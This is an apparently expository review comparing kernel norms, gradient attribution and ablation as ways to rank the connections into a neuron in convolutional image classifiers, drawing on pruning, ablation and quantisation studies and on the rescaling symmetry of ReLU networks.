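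Dhamdhere and colleagues found that conductance was better than activation times gradient for choosing filters that distinguish between five classes. Over four such tasks, classifiers trained on five filters averaged 69% accuracy when the filters were chosen with conductance and 57% when they were chosen with activation times gradient. With twenty filters, the averages were 88% and 84%.

### Pruning a network down to one feature

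Hamblin and colleagues compared gradient scores directly with weight magnitude in four networks trained on ImageNet (AlexNet, VGG11, Inception and ResNet18) and in a second AlexNet, trained further with a penalty that pushes whole kernels and filters towards zero. They drew 60 filters at random from each network, spread evenly over the convolutional layers from the third to the last, and treated each filter's activations before the ReLU as the feature to preserve.

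For each feature, they scored all the kernels connected to it on 2,000 ImageNet images, two per class, using ActGrad, SNIP and a ten-step version of FORCE. The baselines were mean absolute weight and random deletion. They then kept the top-scoring kernels at 13 levels of sparsity, from 99% down to 0.1%, without retraining. They evaluated each pruned network by the absolute correlation between the feature's new and original activations.

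The three gradient scores performed about equally well, with ActGrad slightly ahead in places, and all three outperformed magnitude in every network. They did so even in the penalised AlexNet, where one would expect the weights to be a good guide because training had already driven many useless kernels close to zero. This result supports the authors' expectation that fewer kernels matter for one feature than for the network's whole task.

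Hamblin and colleagues then used ActGrad to prune the kernels for each of the 896 filters in AlexNet's last three convolutional layers. In the penalised version, every feature kept a correlation above 0.99 after losing half its kernels. With less than a fifth of the kernels left, some features deteriorated quickly, while others were preserved with only one kernel in a thousand.

Filter 56 in AlexNet's third convolutional layer depends on 12,864 kernels, but a circuit of 13 produced activations highly correlated with the filter's original ones. The circuit is small enough to show in one diagram, from the pixels to the feature. Its strongest connections appear to detect a magenta dot at the middle right of the image patch, a far simpler pattern than the filter's feature visualisation suggests.

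### What the comparison means for the kernel norm

This is strong evidence that gradients are better than magnitude for choosing a circuit that spans many layers, but weaker evidence about ranking the inputs of one neuron by kernel norm. The magnitude baseline ranks kernels from all the layers below the target in a single list. If one layer has larger weights than another for reasons unrelated to importance, its kernels crowd out the rest. In an extreme case, the selected circuit leaves out a whole layer and cuts the feature off from the image. Hamblin and colleagues give such a circuit a correlation of zero.

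Gradient scores can suffer from the same imbalance. In circuits with a tenth of the kernels, unadjusted ActGrad kept almost all the first-layer kernels of the penalised AlexNet. Rescaling the scores within each layer reduced this share to 35–60%. The rescaling improved some features and damaged others. The adjustment was reported for ActGrad but not for magnitude, which may have needed it more.

The magnitude baseline also hardly depends on the feature. In a simple stack of layers, it ranks all the kernels beneath a layer identically for any two filters in that layer. Only the filters' own incoming kernels differ. Magnitude therefore can't be used to find separate circuits for the two filters, even if it orders each filter's direct inputs well. Researchers usually apply the kernel norm to those direct inputs, where the gradient contributes least because all the inputs share it.

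Two smaller details favour the gradient scores. They were computed on the same 2,000 images used to test the circuits, whereas the magnitude scores used no images. The baseline is also a mean of absolute weights rather than an L2 norm, and the two can rank kernels differently. A direct test would delete one neuron's inputs in order of either L2 norm or mean absolute contribution, and compare the effects on its activations.

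Molchanov and colleagues compared whole filters, rather than kernels, within layers. They removed feature maps one by one, recorded the absolute change in the loss, and checked how well scores that take less compute reproduced the resulting order. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Network and dataset | Filter norm | Activation × gradient |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, flowers | 0.17 | 0.77 |
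| AlexNet, birds | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| VGG-16, flowers | 0.19 | 0.60 |
| VGG-16, birds | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.57 | 0.58 |

Activation times gradient predicts influence on the loss much better than the filter norm in four rows, and equally well in the last. In those four rows, a network trained on ImageNet had been adapted to flowers or birds, while the last row used the task for which the network was originally trained. A possible explanation is that the adapted network's weights still largely reflected what had been useful for ImageNet, while the gradients came from the new task.

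### Separate circuits for terriers and metal cylinders

Attribution can also show which connections matter for a particular kind of image, which weights alone can't. Filter 9 in the fifth convolutional layer of the penalised AlexNet responds strongly to terrier faces and to metal cylinders with horizontal lines. Hamblin and colleagues wanted to know whether the filter detects some hidden feature they share, or whether separate computations end at the same filter.

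They scored the kernels once on the terrier images and once on the cylinder images, and pruned a circuit for each. Each circuit preserved the responses to its own category down to high sparsity, but lost the responses to the other category at much lower sparsity. The two circuits used largely the same kernels in the first layer and diverged in later layers. As a control, the authors mixed the images, split them at random into halves and pruned a circuit for each half. These two circuits shared most of their kernels, and each preserved the responses to the other half as well as to its own.

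The control matters because any two sets of images would produce slightly different scores. With it, the result is good evidence for separate computations, which neither the kernel norm nor any other ranking that ignores the input can reveal. This filter came from a search for filters whose strongest images fall into clusters, so it gives little indication of how common such cases are, but a filter that responds to monkey faces and written text showed a similar split.

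A filter that doesn't so obviously respond to two different things could also be split into separate circuits. The filter detects concentric circles, and Hamblin and colleagues pruned for its response to a single arc at one rotation. The resulting circuit still responded to arcs of other sizes at that rotation but not to arcs at other rotations. A circuit for a different rotation shared fewer than a tenth of its kernels with this one.

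### When a preserved response misleads

These experiments judge a circuit by whether it reproduces the original response. *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh et al., 2021) shows that this isn't enough. Deleting an active neuron changes the next layer's inputs and can activate neurons that were inactive on the image. A pruned network may then give the right answer through a path the original network didn't use.

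To demonstrate this, they wrote an algorithm that repeatedly deletes the least relevant active neuron and leaves silent ones alone. They ran it on VGG-16 for 1,000 ImageNet images. When a tenth of the neurons remained, about 69% of them had been silent in the original network. The algorithm was designed to fail this way, so the figure doesn't estimate how often ordinary pruning fails. But an existing method that learns which neurons to keep had the same problem to a lesser degree. The corresponding figure was about 8% in its most favourable setting.

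Khakzar and colleagues propose choosing neurons by their contribution to the response, measured with either activation times gradient or integrated gradients. Both methods give silent neurons a score of zero, so the resulting pathways exclude those neurons by construction. As a more independent check, the researchers generated images that maximise the response while only the chosen pathway is active. With 2% of the neurons left, pathways chosen by contribution produced recognisable parts of the original object, while most of those chosen by pruning produced something like noise.

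Hamblin and colleagues select kernels by contribution, as Khakzar and colleagues recommend. Their 13-kernel circuit could still work partly through neurons that are silent in the full network. A high correlation wouldn't reveal this, but comparing the circuit's intermediate activations with the full network's would.

### The choice of images and baseline

Attribution can miss connections that matter only on images outside the sample, which is one argument for starting from the weights. In a sample of 2,000 photographs with two per class, an edge detector may have plenty of relevant images, but a feature specific to one breed of dog would have only two. Using more images reduces the problem, and for a question about terriers, depending on the sample is an advantage. Still, a connection with a large norm and almost no attribution should be checked further.

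More data is less help in choosing a baseline. Activation times gradient implicitly compares each activation with zero, and integrated gradients requires an explicit baseline. Khakzar and colleagues argue that zero suits hidden neurons better than pixels, because a zero after a ReLU means that the neuron's feature is absent, whereas a black pixel may be part of the object.

This is reasonable for a neuron that detects something, but it hides the influence of an inhibitor on a neuron it has silenced. In the example with A, B and C, integrated gradients from zero activations to the second image assigns nothing to C, because the pre-activation is negative along the whole path. The neuron's output on the second image is also the same as its output with no input, so there is no difference to explain. If we start from the activations on the first image instead, the output falls from 10 to 0, and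 integrated gradients assigns −6 of that to C and −4 to B. C therefore accounts for most of why the neuron fired on the first image and not on the second.

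## The case for testing influence by ablation

If a channel influences a neuron, the neuron would behave differently without it. This is a causal claim, and researchers who favour ablation test it by removing the channel and measuring what changes. On this view, a kernel norm or a gradient score is only a prediction of the result. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, note that it is hard to silence a single neuron in a living brain, whereas researchers can silence any unit in an artificial network and observe how all the others respond. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, object that gradients are local and can misjudge a component when the network is highly non-linear. One such case is input C in the earlier three-input example, which has a gradient score of zero.

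However, a researcher using ablation also has to choose what to remove, what to put in its place and where to measure the effect.

### Removing one connection or a whole channel

Removing a channel changes the input to every neuron in the next layer, while removing a connection changes the input to only one. *Circuit Breaking* (2023) describes removing a connection by computing the receiving neuron as if the source were zero. The source keeps its real value for every other neuron that receives it. In a convolutional layer, this amounts to setting one kernel to zero.

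A kernel norm describes one connection, so it should be tested by removing only that connection. Suppose channel A feeds neurons P, Q and R through kernels with norms 3, 6 and 12. Removing A mixes the effects of all three kernels, and it could do a lot of damage through its effect on R even if A hardly matters to P.

If the target is the next neuron's pre-activation, we can work out the result in advance. The pre-activation is a sum, so deleting a kernel changes it at each position by exactly the contribution that the kernel was making. The average absolute change is therefore the mean absolute contribution. We could also replace the contribution with its average, or with its value on another image. With **w**, **μ** and Σ as in the variance calculation for the kernel norm, and assuming that the channel's statistics are the same at every position, the mean squared changes are:

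| Replacement for the contribution | Mean squared change in the pre-activation |
|---|---|
| Zero | **w**ᵀΣ**w** + (**w**·**μ**)² |
| Its average | **w**ᵀΣ**w** |
| Its value on another image | 2**w**ᵀΣ**w** |

The second and third replacements always rank a neuron's inputs the same way. Replacement with zero can rank them differently because it also counts a channel's constant contribution. The kernel norm approximates the variance **w**ᵀΣ**w**, so for this target it estimates the result of mean replacement without running the ablation, and the estimate is as good as the norm's assumptions. Ablation is more informative when the target comes after the neuron's ReLU, because the inputs' effects no longer add.

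Researchers rarely run the matching test on kernels. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) describes two ways to connect features in adjacent layers, either by using the weights between them or by ablating one feature and finding what changes most in the next layer. In *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) compared weight size with ablation, but for individual weights. They set one weight at a time to zero in LeNet-5 (a small early network), ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, and measured accuracy. Of the 10% of weights whose removal reduced accuracy most, at most slightly more than 25% were also in the 10% with the largest absolute values. If the two rankings were unrelated, the overlap would be about 10%.

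This result is weaker evidence against weight size than it seems, because accuracy is a poor measure of such a small intervention's effect. Chen and colleagues warn that removing one weight from a large network changes accuracy by little more than noise, so their ranking is most reliable for LeNet-5. In another experiment, they added the same small amount to every weight in a group. ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 45 percentage points when the group was the largest tenth of the weights, 15 points when it was the next tenth, and 6 points when it was a random tenth. The largest weights matter as a group, though some of their effect may come from the layers they belong to, because the weights were ranked across the whole network.

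### Zero, the average or another image

Li and Janson distinguish two ways that replacing activations can do damage. It deletes information about the current input, which is the effect we want to measure, and it can also insert false information, which they call spoofing. If we replace a wheel detector's activations with those from a photograph of a bus, the later layers lose information about the wheels in the current image and also receive evidence of wheels that aren't there.

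To limit spoofing, Li and Janson propose optimal ablation, which replaces the component with the constant that does the least damage, found by gradient descent. They tested it on GPT-2-small, a small language model, using sentences that the model has to complete with the right name. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11% of the damage of zero ablation, 33% of that of mean ablation and 18% of that of resampling (using a value from another input). No fixed replacement can do less damage than the optimal one, so the direction of the result was certain in advance. But the size of the gap suggests that most of the damage in the usual tests came from the replacement itself.

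The choice of replacement can also change the ranking. Li and Janson compared each method with a more careful intervention that took the replacement from a matched sentence with different names. The rank correlation with that intervention was 0.59 for zero ablation, 0.83 for both mean ablation and resampling, and 0.91 for optimal ablation.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, removed increasing numbers of feature maps from convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. Setting the maps to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their average activations, probably because zero is a normal output for a ReLU. A neuron that rarely fires, such as the InceptionV1 curve detector that responds to clocks, would not normally be weakly active everywhere. Before the ReLU, however, zero would be an unusually high value for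 that neuron.

More recent work, mostly on language models, hasn't shown that either zero or mean ablation is better in general. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value for the model and repeats its main experiments with mean ablation. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) found that mean ablation gave more variable results, and kept zero ablation. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) points out that the two measure different things, since zero ablation removes a component's average output along with its variation, while mean ablation removes only the variation.

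Whether a connection belongs to a circuit can depend on the ablation method. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) gives the example of a connection that carries only information about position. Zero ablation shows that the model needs this connection, but resampling shows no effect because the replacement input has the same position information.

The choice of replacement value probably matters most when researchers remove nearly all of a network. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) kept only a circuit in a language model and replaced all the other components. The original prediction survived in 33% of cases when the replacements were zeros and in 3% when they were resampled values. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) also reports results consistent with sensitivity to the replacement growing as more connections are removed. By that reasoning, the 13-kernel circuit that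 Hamblin and colleagues found in AlexNet by deleting all the other kernels depends more on the replacement value than a test of one connection would.

### Accuracy overall and accuracy by class

Whole-channel ablation has a longer record in vision networks, and the results depend heavily on what researchers measure. Morcos and colleagues wanted to know whether units that respond mainly to one class are especially important. They defined a unit's class selectivity as

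$$\text{selectivity}=\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{-\max}}$$

where μ_max is the unit's average activation on its favourite class and μ_−max is its average on all the others. A unit that averages 3 on dogs and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. They then set units to zero one at a time and recorded the change in the loss on test images.

Selectivity was a poor guide to how much damage removing a unit would do. In a small fully connected network trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095. In an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, it was −0.428, so removing more selective feature maps tended to do less damage, though early layers accounted for most of this relationship. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, removing selective feature maps again did no more damage than removing unselective ones.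 Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective units could mislead researchers about how a network works.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, responded by measuring accuracy separately for each class. They used AlexNet and ResNet18, trained on either ImageNet or Places, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. They removed a unit by setting its weights and bias to zero.

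One unit in the fifth convolutional layer of the Places AlexNet responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on "youth hostel" and by 15 on "bedroom". With 200 validation images per class, these two classes lost 76 correct answers, while the net loss over all 73,000 images was only about 146. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

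For more than half of the units in that layer, removing the unit made at least one class lose over 10 points, although the overall loss from removing any single unit was below 1 point. A few classes gained slightly from a removal, which helped keep the overall loss small.

With 365 classes, almost any change to the network will appear to sharply reduce accuracy on one of them by chance. To control for this, Zhou and colleagues rotated a layer's activations into random directions, deleted one direction at a time and rotated the result back. The most affected class typically lost less accuracy than when they deleted a real unit, so the effect of deleting a unit isn't just a result of picking the worst of many classes. They also removed units one after another, each time choosing the one that most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing five units this way lowered accuracy on the class by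 about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random units made a negligible difference.

Zhou and colleagues also looked for properties that predict the damage. Only the L1 norm of a unit's filter tracked overall damage in the expected direction. Removing units with larger norms tended to reduce accuracy more. Removing more selective units tended to reduce it less, in agreement with Morcos and colleagues. Both a large norm and high selectivity predicted a larger loss in the worst-hit class, but the relationship with selectivity was weak. Barrett and colleagues give a correlation of about −0.22, which is negative because a loss of accuracy counts as a negative change.

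This is evidence that the filter norm is related to influence on accuracy, but the comparison doesn't test the kernel norms that would rank the bed unit as an input to later neurons. It also covers all the units in the network, so differences between layers may explain part of the correlation.

Zhou and colleagues used other properties of a unit to predict which class would lose the most accuracy when the unit was ablated. They trained a simple classifier on units from three copies of AlexNet, using how well each unit's activations matched labelled visual concepts such as beds. The classifier was correct for 39% of the units in two other copies. A unit's norm can't show which class is most affected, because it is one number for all classes.

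Training methods affect how much single-unit ablation can reveal. When Zhou and colleagues added batch normalisation to all five convolutional layers of AlexNet, accuracy stayed about the same, but removing one unit did less damage to the class it affected most. Randomly switching off half of the fifth layer's channels during training reduced this damage much further, but lowered accuracy by 2%. Removing units in the fourth layer then did more damage, as if class-specific information had moved there. Morcos and colleagues likewise found that networks trained with batch normalisation had less selective feature maps and were more robust to losing many of them.

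### The objection to removing one unit at a time

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, argue that both sides of this debate relied too much on single-unit ablation. Removing a unit shows how a trained network performs without something it had throughout training, but not whether the network needed to learn that kind of unit.

They tested this by adding a term to the training loss that rewards or penalises selectivity. Penalising it raised the test accuracy of a ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet by more than 2%. In a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10, they cut average selectivity by a factor of about 20 and lost only about 2% in accuracy. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network they tried.

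So networks can learn to classify images with very few selective units, but an ordinary network may still use the selective units it has. The Places AlexNet might have learned to recognise bedrooms in some other way, but it learned a bed detector and depends on it. Someone who ranks the connections of a trained network wants to know about that network, so this part of the objection doesn't count against ablation for their purpose.

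Leavitt and Morcos also object that a network may hold several copies of something important. Removing any one copy then has little effect, and the researcher may conclude that none of them matters. This problem affects rankings of connections. Suppose the score for the correct class is 5 points ahead of the next one, and two duplicate channels each add 4 points to that lead. Removing either channel leaves a lead of 1, so the answer is still right and accuracy doesn't change. Removing both puts the correct class 3 points behind, and the answer becomes wrong.

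In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) found that removing two units together from a small network for handwritten digits did more damage than the two separate removals combined. *Circuit Condensation* gives a more extreme case from language models. Cutting all the connections in a circuit for a name-completion task lowered accuracy to 0.52, while cutting the same number of random connections left it at 0.98. Yet only 15% of the circuit's connections mattered when cut alone.

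The result also depends on where we measure. In the example, removing either channel lowers the class score by 4, so both channels look important if we record the score instead of the accuracy. If both feed the same neuron, their contributions to its pre-activation also add up exactly. One duplicate can mask the effect of removing the other only after a non-linear step, such as a ReLU or the choice of the highest-scoring class. This is another reason to test a kernel-norm ranking on the next neuron's pre-activation, even if we ultimately care about accuracy.

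### Zeroing a channel before batch normalisation

Setting a filter's weights and bias to zero silences the channel in a plain convolutional layer. If batch normalisation follows, it receives a zero at every position and puts out

$$y=\beta-\frac{\gamma\,\mathrm{E}[x]}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[x]+\epsilon}}$$

Suppose the channel had a mean of −3 and a standard deviation of 1.5 before normalisation, with γ = 2 and β = 1. The output is then 1 + 2 × 3/1.5 = 5 at every position of every image. The channel's normal output has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, so the channel that was meant to be silent is now strongly active everywhere. If the mean were +3 instead, the same procedure would give an output of −3, which the ReLU would turn into the intended zero.

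Meyes and colleagues removed filters from a VGG-19 with batch normalisation by setting their incoming weights and biases to zero. Unless they also changed the normalisation parameters, some of those filters may have output a positive constant, which could account for part of the measured damage. Setting the channel to zero after the batch normalisation and the ReLU avoids this problem, as does setting γ and β to zero.

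Deleting a single kernel causes a milder version of the problem. If its contribution averages 10, and the neuron's pre-activation has a standard deviation of 5 with γ = 1, the normalised value drops by 2 on average. The drop includes a constant shift that the network could have absorbed into β. Replacing the contribution with its average avoids this shift and tests only the part that varies between images. The network must also be in inference mode, or batch normalisation will recompute the mean and variance and hide some of the effect.

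### Controls and what they cost

Even a sensible replacement disturbs the network, and if that part of the network is sensitive, any disturbance of that size may harm performance. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) introduces a control for this in image classifiers built from blocks, which are much larger units than channels. Replacing a block's output with its average adds a change to the network's internal signal. The control adds the same change with its channels shuffled, so that its size and location stay the same but it no longer matches what the block computed.

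In the smallest version of MambaVision, which combines attention blocks with Mamba blocks, real and shuffled changes did almost equal damage. The difference, averaged over the blocks, was between −0.044 and +0.016 points. Most of the measured effect of removing a block came from where the disturbance entered the network. The same control detected a difference in DeiT-Small, a network with only attention blocks, where real removal did up to 4.2 points more damage than the shuffled version. But removing one block from the MambaVision network did only 0.34 points of damage on average, so there was little to explain.

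When all the attention blocks were removed together, the same network lost 20.6 points, about seven times the sum of the losses from removing each block separately. It lost 7.8 points when the blocks' changes were shuffled but kept aligned from block to block. The blocks therefore carry information that the network needs, which removing them one at a time had mostly failed to show.

A similar control would work for a kernel. We could subtract the contribution the kernel made on another image instead of its contribution on the current one. If this worsens the class scores just as much, the kernel's content hardly matters to them, and the neuron is sensitive only to changes of that size.

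Testing interactions takes more ablations than testing single units. A neuron in mixed3b has up to 256 inputs from mixed3a, which makes 256 single removals but 32,640 pairs. Shapley values are a more general remedy that averages a unit's effect over all the orders in which the units could be removed, so each duplicate channel in the earlier example would get half the credit. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a method called Neuron Shapley uses estimated Shapley values to account for units that work together. Exact values would require testing every subset of units, and the number of subsets doubles with each added unit.

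In Kousar and Zia's tests, one pass over 50,000 images took about 2 minutes on an older graphics processor, and testing one block with six controls took 14 minutes. At 2 minutes per test, removing each of a neuron's 256 inputs would take about eight and a half hours, and removing every pair would take 45 days. Testing all 122,880 connections between mixed3a and mixed3b would take more than five months. Optimal ablation adds a search for the best constant each time. Using fewer images would shorten all these times, and activation times gradient can estimate the effects of single removals with little compute.

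These running times apply when the target is the class score or the accuracy. When the target is the next neuron's pre-activation, one pass over the images records all the contributions, and the effect of removing any input or pair of inputs can be calculated by addition. A researcher with a more distant target can use the kernel norm to choose 50 inputs and ablate only those, which takes under two hours at the same speed. A random sample of low-ranked inputs is worth adding, because ablating only the top-ranked inputs can't reveal an important connection with a low norm.

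## How activation scale changes the ranking

Suppose two input channels feed the same neuron through 1×1 kernels. Channel A has a weight of 0.9, and its activations have a standard deviation of 0.1 over the dataset. Channel B has a weight of 0.3, and its activations have a standard deviation of 1.0. A's kernel norm is three times B's, so ranking by norm puts A first. But the standard deviation of A's contribution to the neuron is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, while that of B's is 0.3 × 1.0 = 0.30. If these are the only inputs and they are uncorrelated, B accounts for 92% of the variance in the neuron's pre-activation.

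This problem also occurs in linear regression. Ye, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Rethinking the Smaller-Norm-Less-Informative Assumption in Channel Pruning of Convolution Layers*, point out that coefficients indicate which predictors are important only if the predictors are normalised first. The coefficient for height is a thousand times smaller when height is measured in millimetres rather than metres, although height predicts equally well in either unit. A channel's activations have no fixed unit, so the size of a network's weights can be misleading in the same way.

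### One function, many sets of norms

Now multiply A's activations by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10.

| | Norm of A | Norm of B | Contribution of A | Contribution of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| After rescaling A | 0.09 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

The norm now puts B first, by a factor of 3.3, and the contributions are the same as before. In fact the whole network computes the same function. This is the rescaling symmetry of ReLU networks, and it follows from one property of the ReLU. For any positive number *c*,

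$$\max(cz,0)=c\,\max(z,0)$$

To scale channel *i* by *c*, we multiply all the weights in its filter, and its bias, by *c*. Its pre-activation becomes $c\,z_i$, and its activation becomes $c\,a_i$. We then divide every kernel that reads from channel *i* by *c*. The channel's contribution to neuron *j* is now

$$\sum_u \frac{K_{ij}(u)}{c}\; c\,a_i(p+u)=\sum_u K_{ij}(u)\,a_i(p+u)=c_{ij}(p)$$

Every neuron that reads from channel *i* receives the same contribution as before, so nothing after that point changes on any image.

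We can choose a different *c* for each channel, and setting $c_i=\|K_{ij}\|/t_i$ gives the inputs of neuron *j* any norms $t_i$ we like. If none of the kernels is zero, we can therefore make the norms rank a neuron's inputs in any order without changing the function the network computes, so the ranking depends partly on which weights we use to represent that function.

We can't choose the order of inputs for each neuron separately, because dividing A's outgoing weights by 10 affects every neuron that A feeds. The list of a channel's strongest outputs is just as unreliable, because we can rescale the neurons that the channel feeds.

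Contributions and the effects of ablation don't depend on the choice of scales. Neither does activation times gradient, because the activation grows by a factor of *c* while the gradient shrinks by the same factor. The average gradient alone, which Leino and colleagues use to rank units, shrinks by a factor of *c*, so a measure computed on real images can still depend on the choice of scales.

*A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2024) addresses the same difficulty in comparing two sets of weights. Rescaling one set can make the distance between the two as large as we like without changing what either network computes. The paper instead uses the products of weights along paths from the input to the output, where each *c* cancels against a 1/*c*.

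Expanded weights benefit from the same cancellation. In the Distill article, multiplying the weights on either side of a narrow 1×1 convolution cancelled the scales of the channels in the middle. The scales of the channels at the start of the product remain unless the product starts at the pixels. A large network has too many products that start at the pixels to list them all. *Path-conditioned training* (2026) puts the number of paths in ResNet18 at around 10⁵³. The sum of the products' absolute values is easier to compute, and Gonon and colleagues did so for a ResNet18 in 15 milliseconds.

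The symmetry is exact for ReLUs and for max and average pooling, but some common components restrict it. Local response normalisation, which InceptionV1 uses in places, breaks the symmetry for the channels it acts on, because scaling one channel changes the divisor for its neighbours. In a network with skip connections, several layers may write to the same channel, so we would have to rescale them together. These exceptions restrict which networks are equivalent but don't make activation scales equal, so A and B could still be in the wrong order.

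### The scales that training produces

Someone who uses norms can reply that activation scales aren't random, because training produces them and may favour scales that make the norms comparable.

A theorem supports this. In *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, Du, Hu and Lee (2018) proved that for every hidden neuron in a fully connected ReLU network without normalisation layers, the squared norm of its incoming weights minus the squared norm of its outgoing weights stays constant throughout training. They assumed gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

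The rescaling symmetry gives a short derivation. Let $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ be the neuron's incoming and outgoing weights. The loss *L* doesn't change when we replace them with $c\,w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}/c$, so its derivative with respect to *c* is zero. At *c* = 1 this means that

$$w_{\text{in}}\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{\text{in}}}=w_{\text{out}}\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{\text{out}}}$$

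Under gradient flow, each weight changes at a rate of minus its gradient, so

$$\frac{d}{dt}\|w\|^2=-2\,w\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

The two squared norms therefore change at the same rate, and their difference stays fixed. Du and colleagues' theorem for convolutional networks covers only whole layers. But this derivation requires only the symmetry, so it also holds for a single convolutional channel, provided we count the bias among the incoming weights.

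If the initial weights are small, the fixed difference is small too, and the ratio of the two norms approaches 1 as the weights grow. For example, a channel that starts with squared norms of 0.3 and 0.1 might end with 9.2 and 9.0. In one experiment, Du and colleagues started a three-layer network with a first layer whose squared norm was about ten times that of the second. After 10,000 steps of ordinary gradient descent, the squared norms were 55.5 and 45.7. The difference was still between 9 and 10, but the ratio had fallen to 1.2.

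Weight decay, a common addition to the loss that penalises the sum of squared weights, pushes in the same direction. Suppose a channel's incoming and outgoing norms are *I* and *O*. After rescaling, its share of the penalty is proportional to

$$c^2I^2+\frac{O^2}{c^2}$$

This sum is smallest when $c^2=O/I$, which makes both squared norms equal *IO*. So weight decay favours the version of the network in which every channel is balanced, among all the equivalent ways to write it. Under gradient flow, a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of squares makes any initial difference between the squared norms decay exponentially at a rate of 2λ.

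This works only if the penalty applies equally to both layers. Ye and colleagues describe a linear network with a penalty on every other layer. Training can then make the penalised weights arbitrarily small by enlarging the others, so the size of the penalised weights no longer indicates their importance. Real training also uses finite steps and often momentum. *Neural Mechanics* (2020) gives equations that include both, along with weight decay, and reports experiments on large networks that agree with the equations.

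Training therefore removes much of the freedom to rescale. But a norm ranking also needs all input channels to have the same activation scale, and balance doesn't guarantee this.

Ranking a neuron's input channels by kernel norm can give the wrong order even when the channels are balanced, because balance concerns a channel's total outgoing weight, while the ranking uses a single kernel. Suppose channel C feeds only one neuron, through a kernel with a norm of 3. Channel D feeds the same neuron and 99 others, each through a kernel with a norm of 2. The total outgoing norms are 3 for C and √(100 × 4) = 20 for D. If both channels are balanced, their filter norms equal these totals. If activation scale is also proportional to filter norm, the contributions of C and D to the shared neuron are in the ratio 3 × 3 to 2 × 20, or 9 to 40, yet the kernel norm ranks C first. This can't happen if all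 channels divide their outgoing weight among the next layer's neurons in the same proportions, but there is no reason to expect that in a network with specialised neurons.

Activation scale also depends on how often a channel's feature appears in the images. A channel that outputs 1 at 1% of positions and 0 elsewhere has a standard deviation of about 0.1, while one that outputs 2 at half of all positions and 0 elsewhere has a standard deviation of 1.0. These could be the original channels A and B, if A detects something rare and B something common. Balanced weights would not remove this difference.

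In that case the norm ranking is easier to defend. A adds 0.9 to the neuron's pre-activation wherever its feature is present, while B adds 0.6 where it is active. A matters less over the whole dataset but more on the images that contain its feature, and a researcher studying a neuron that seldom fires may care more about those images. Still, we need to look at the activations to distinguish this case from one in which A's activations are always tiny.

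### Uneven scales in real networks

The clearest measurements of scale in vision networks come from work on quantisation, which means storing weights with fewer bits. A simple version uses one range of values for a whole layer. If one channel's weights run from −128 to 128 and another's all lie between −0.5 and 0.5, an 8-bit grid over the wider range rounds all of the second channel's weights to zero.

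Nagel, van Baalen and colleagues (2019), in *Data-Free Quantization Through Weight Equalization and Bias Correction*, found strong differences of this kind in MobileNetV2, a classifier designed for small devices. The output channels' weight ranges differed widely in an early depthwise layer, where each output channel uses only one input channel and so has just nine weights, and in several other layers. Storing the network in 8 bits lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 71.72% to 0.12%, about the same as guessing.

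Their remedy, cross-layer equalisation, uses the rescaling symmetry deliberately. Let $r_1$ be the range of a channel's incoming weights and $r_2$ the range of its outgoing weights. Nagel and colleagues choose the scale

$$c=\sqrt{r_2/r_1}$$

so that both ranges become $\sqrt{r_1r_2}$. First they replaced ReLU6, a ReLU with a fixed ceiling of 6, with an ordinary ReLU, because a fixed ceiling would break the symmetry. This lowered full-precision accuracy to 71.70%. Equalisation then left it at 71.70%, while accuracy in 8 bits rose from 0.11% to 69.91%.

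At full precision, the network gives the same answers before and after equalisation, but its weights differ, so ranking kernels by norm could produce different lists for the two versions. If *c* is ten times larger for one input channel than for another, the ratio of their kernel norms changes by a factor of ten. Nagel and colleagues had no reason to compare such lists, but it would be useful to know how much they differ.

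Other networks seem to be less uneven. Storing ResNet18 in 8 bits with one range per layer lowered its accuracy only from 69.7% to 69.2%, whereas MobileNetV1 fell from 70.9% to 0.1%. This evidence is indirect, since rounding can lower accuracy for other reasons, but it suggests that kernel norms are less comparable in the MobileNets. These networks use batch normalisation, whose learned parameters also affect scale, so their uneven ranges don't contradict Du and colleagues' theorem.

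Researchers also sometimes choose a network's scales deliberately. Ye and colleagues rescale channels before pruning a network, because the scales affect how fast training changes different parameters. The method in *Path-conditioned training* likewise chooses among equivalent versions of a network to improve training. A downloaded network may have been rescaled in some such way, and its weights alone don't show whether it was.

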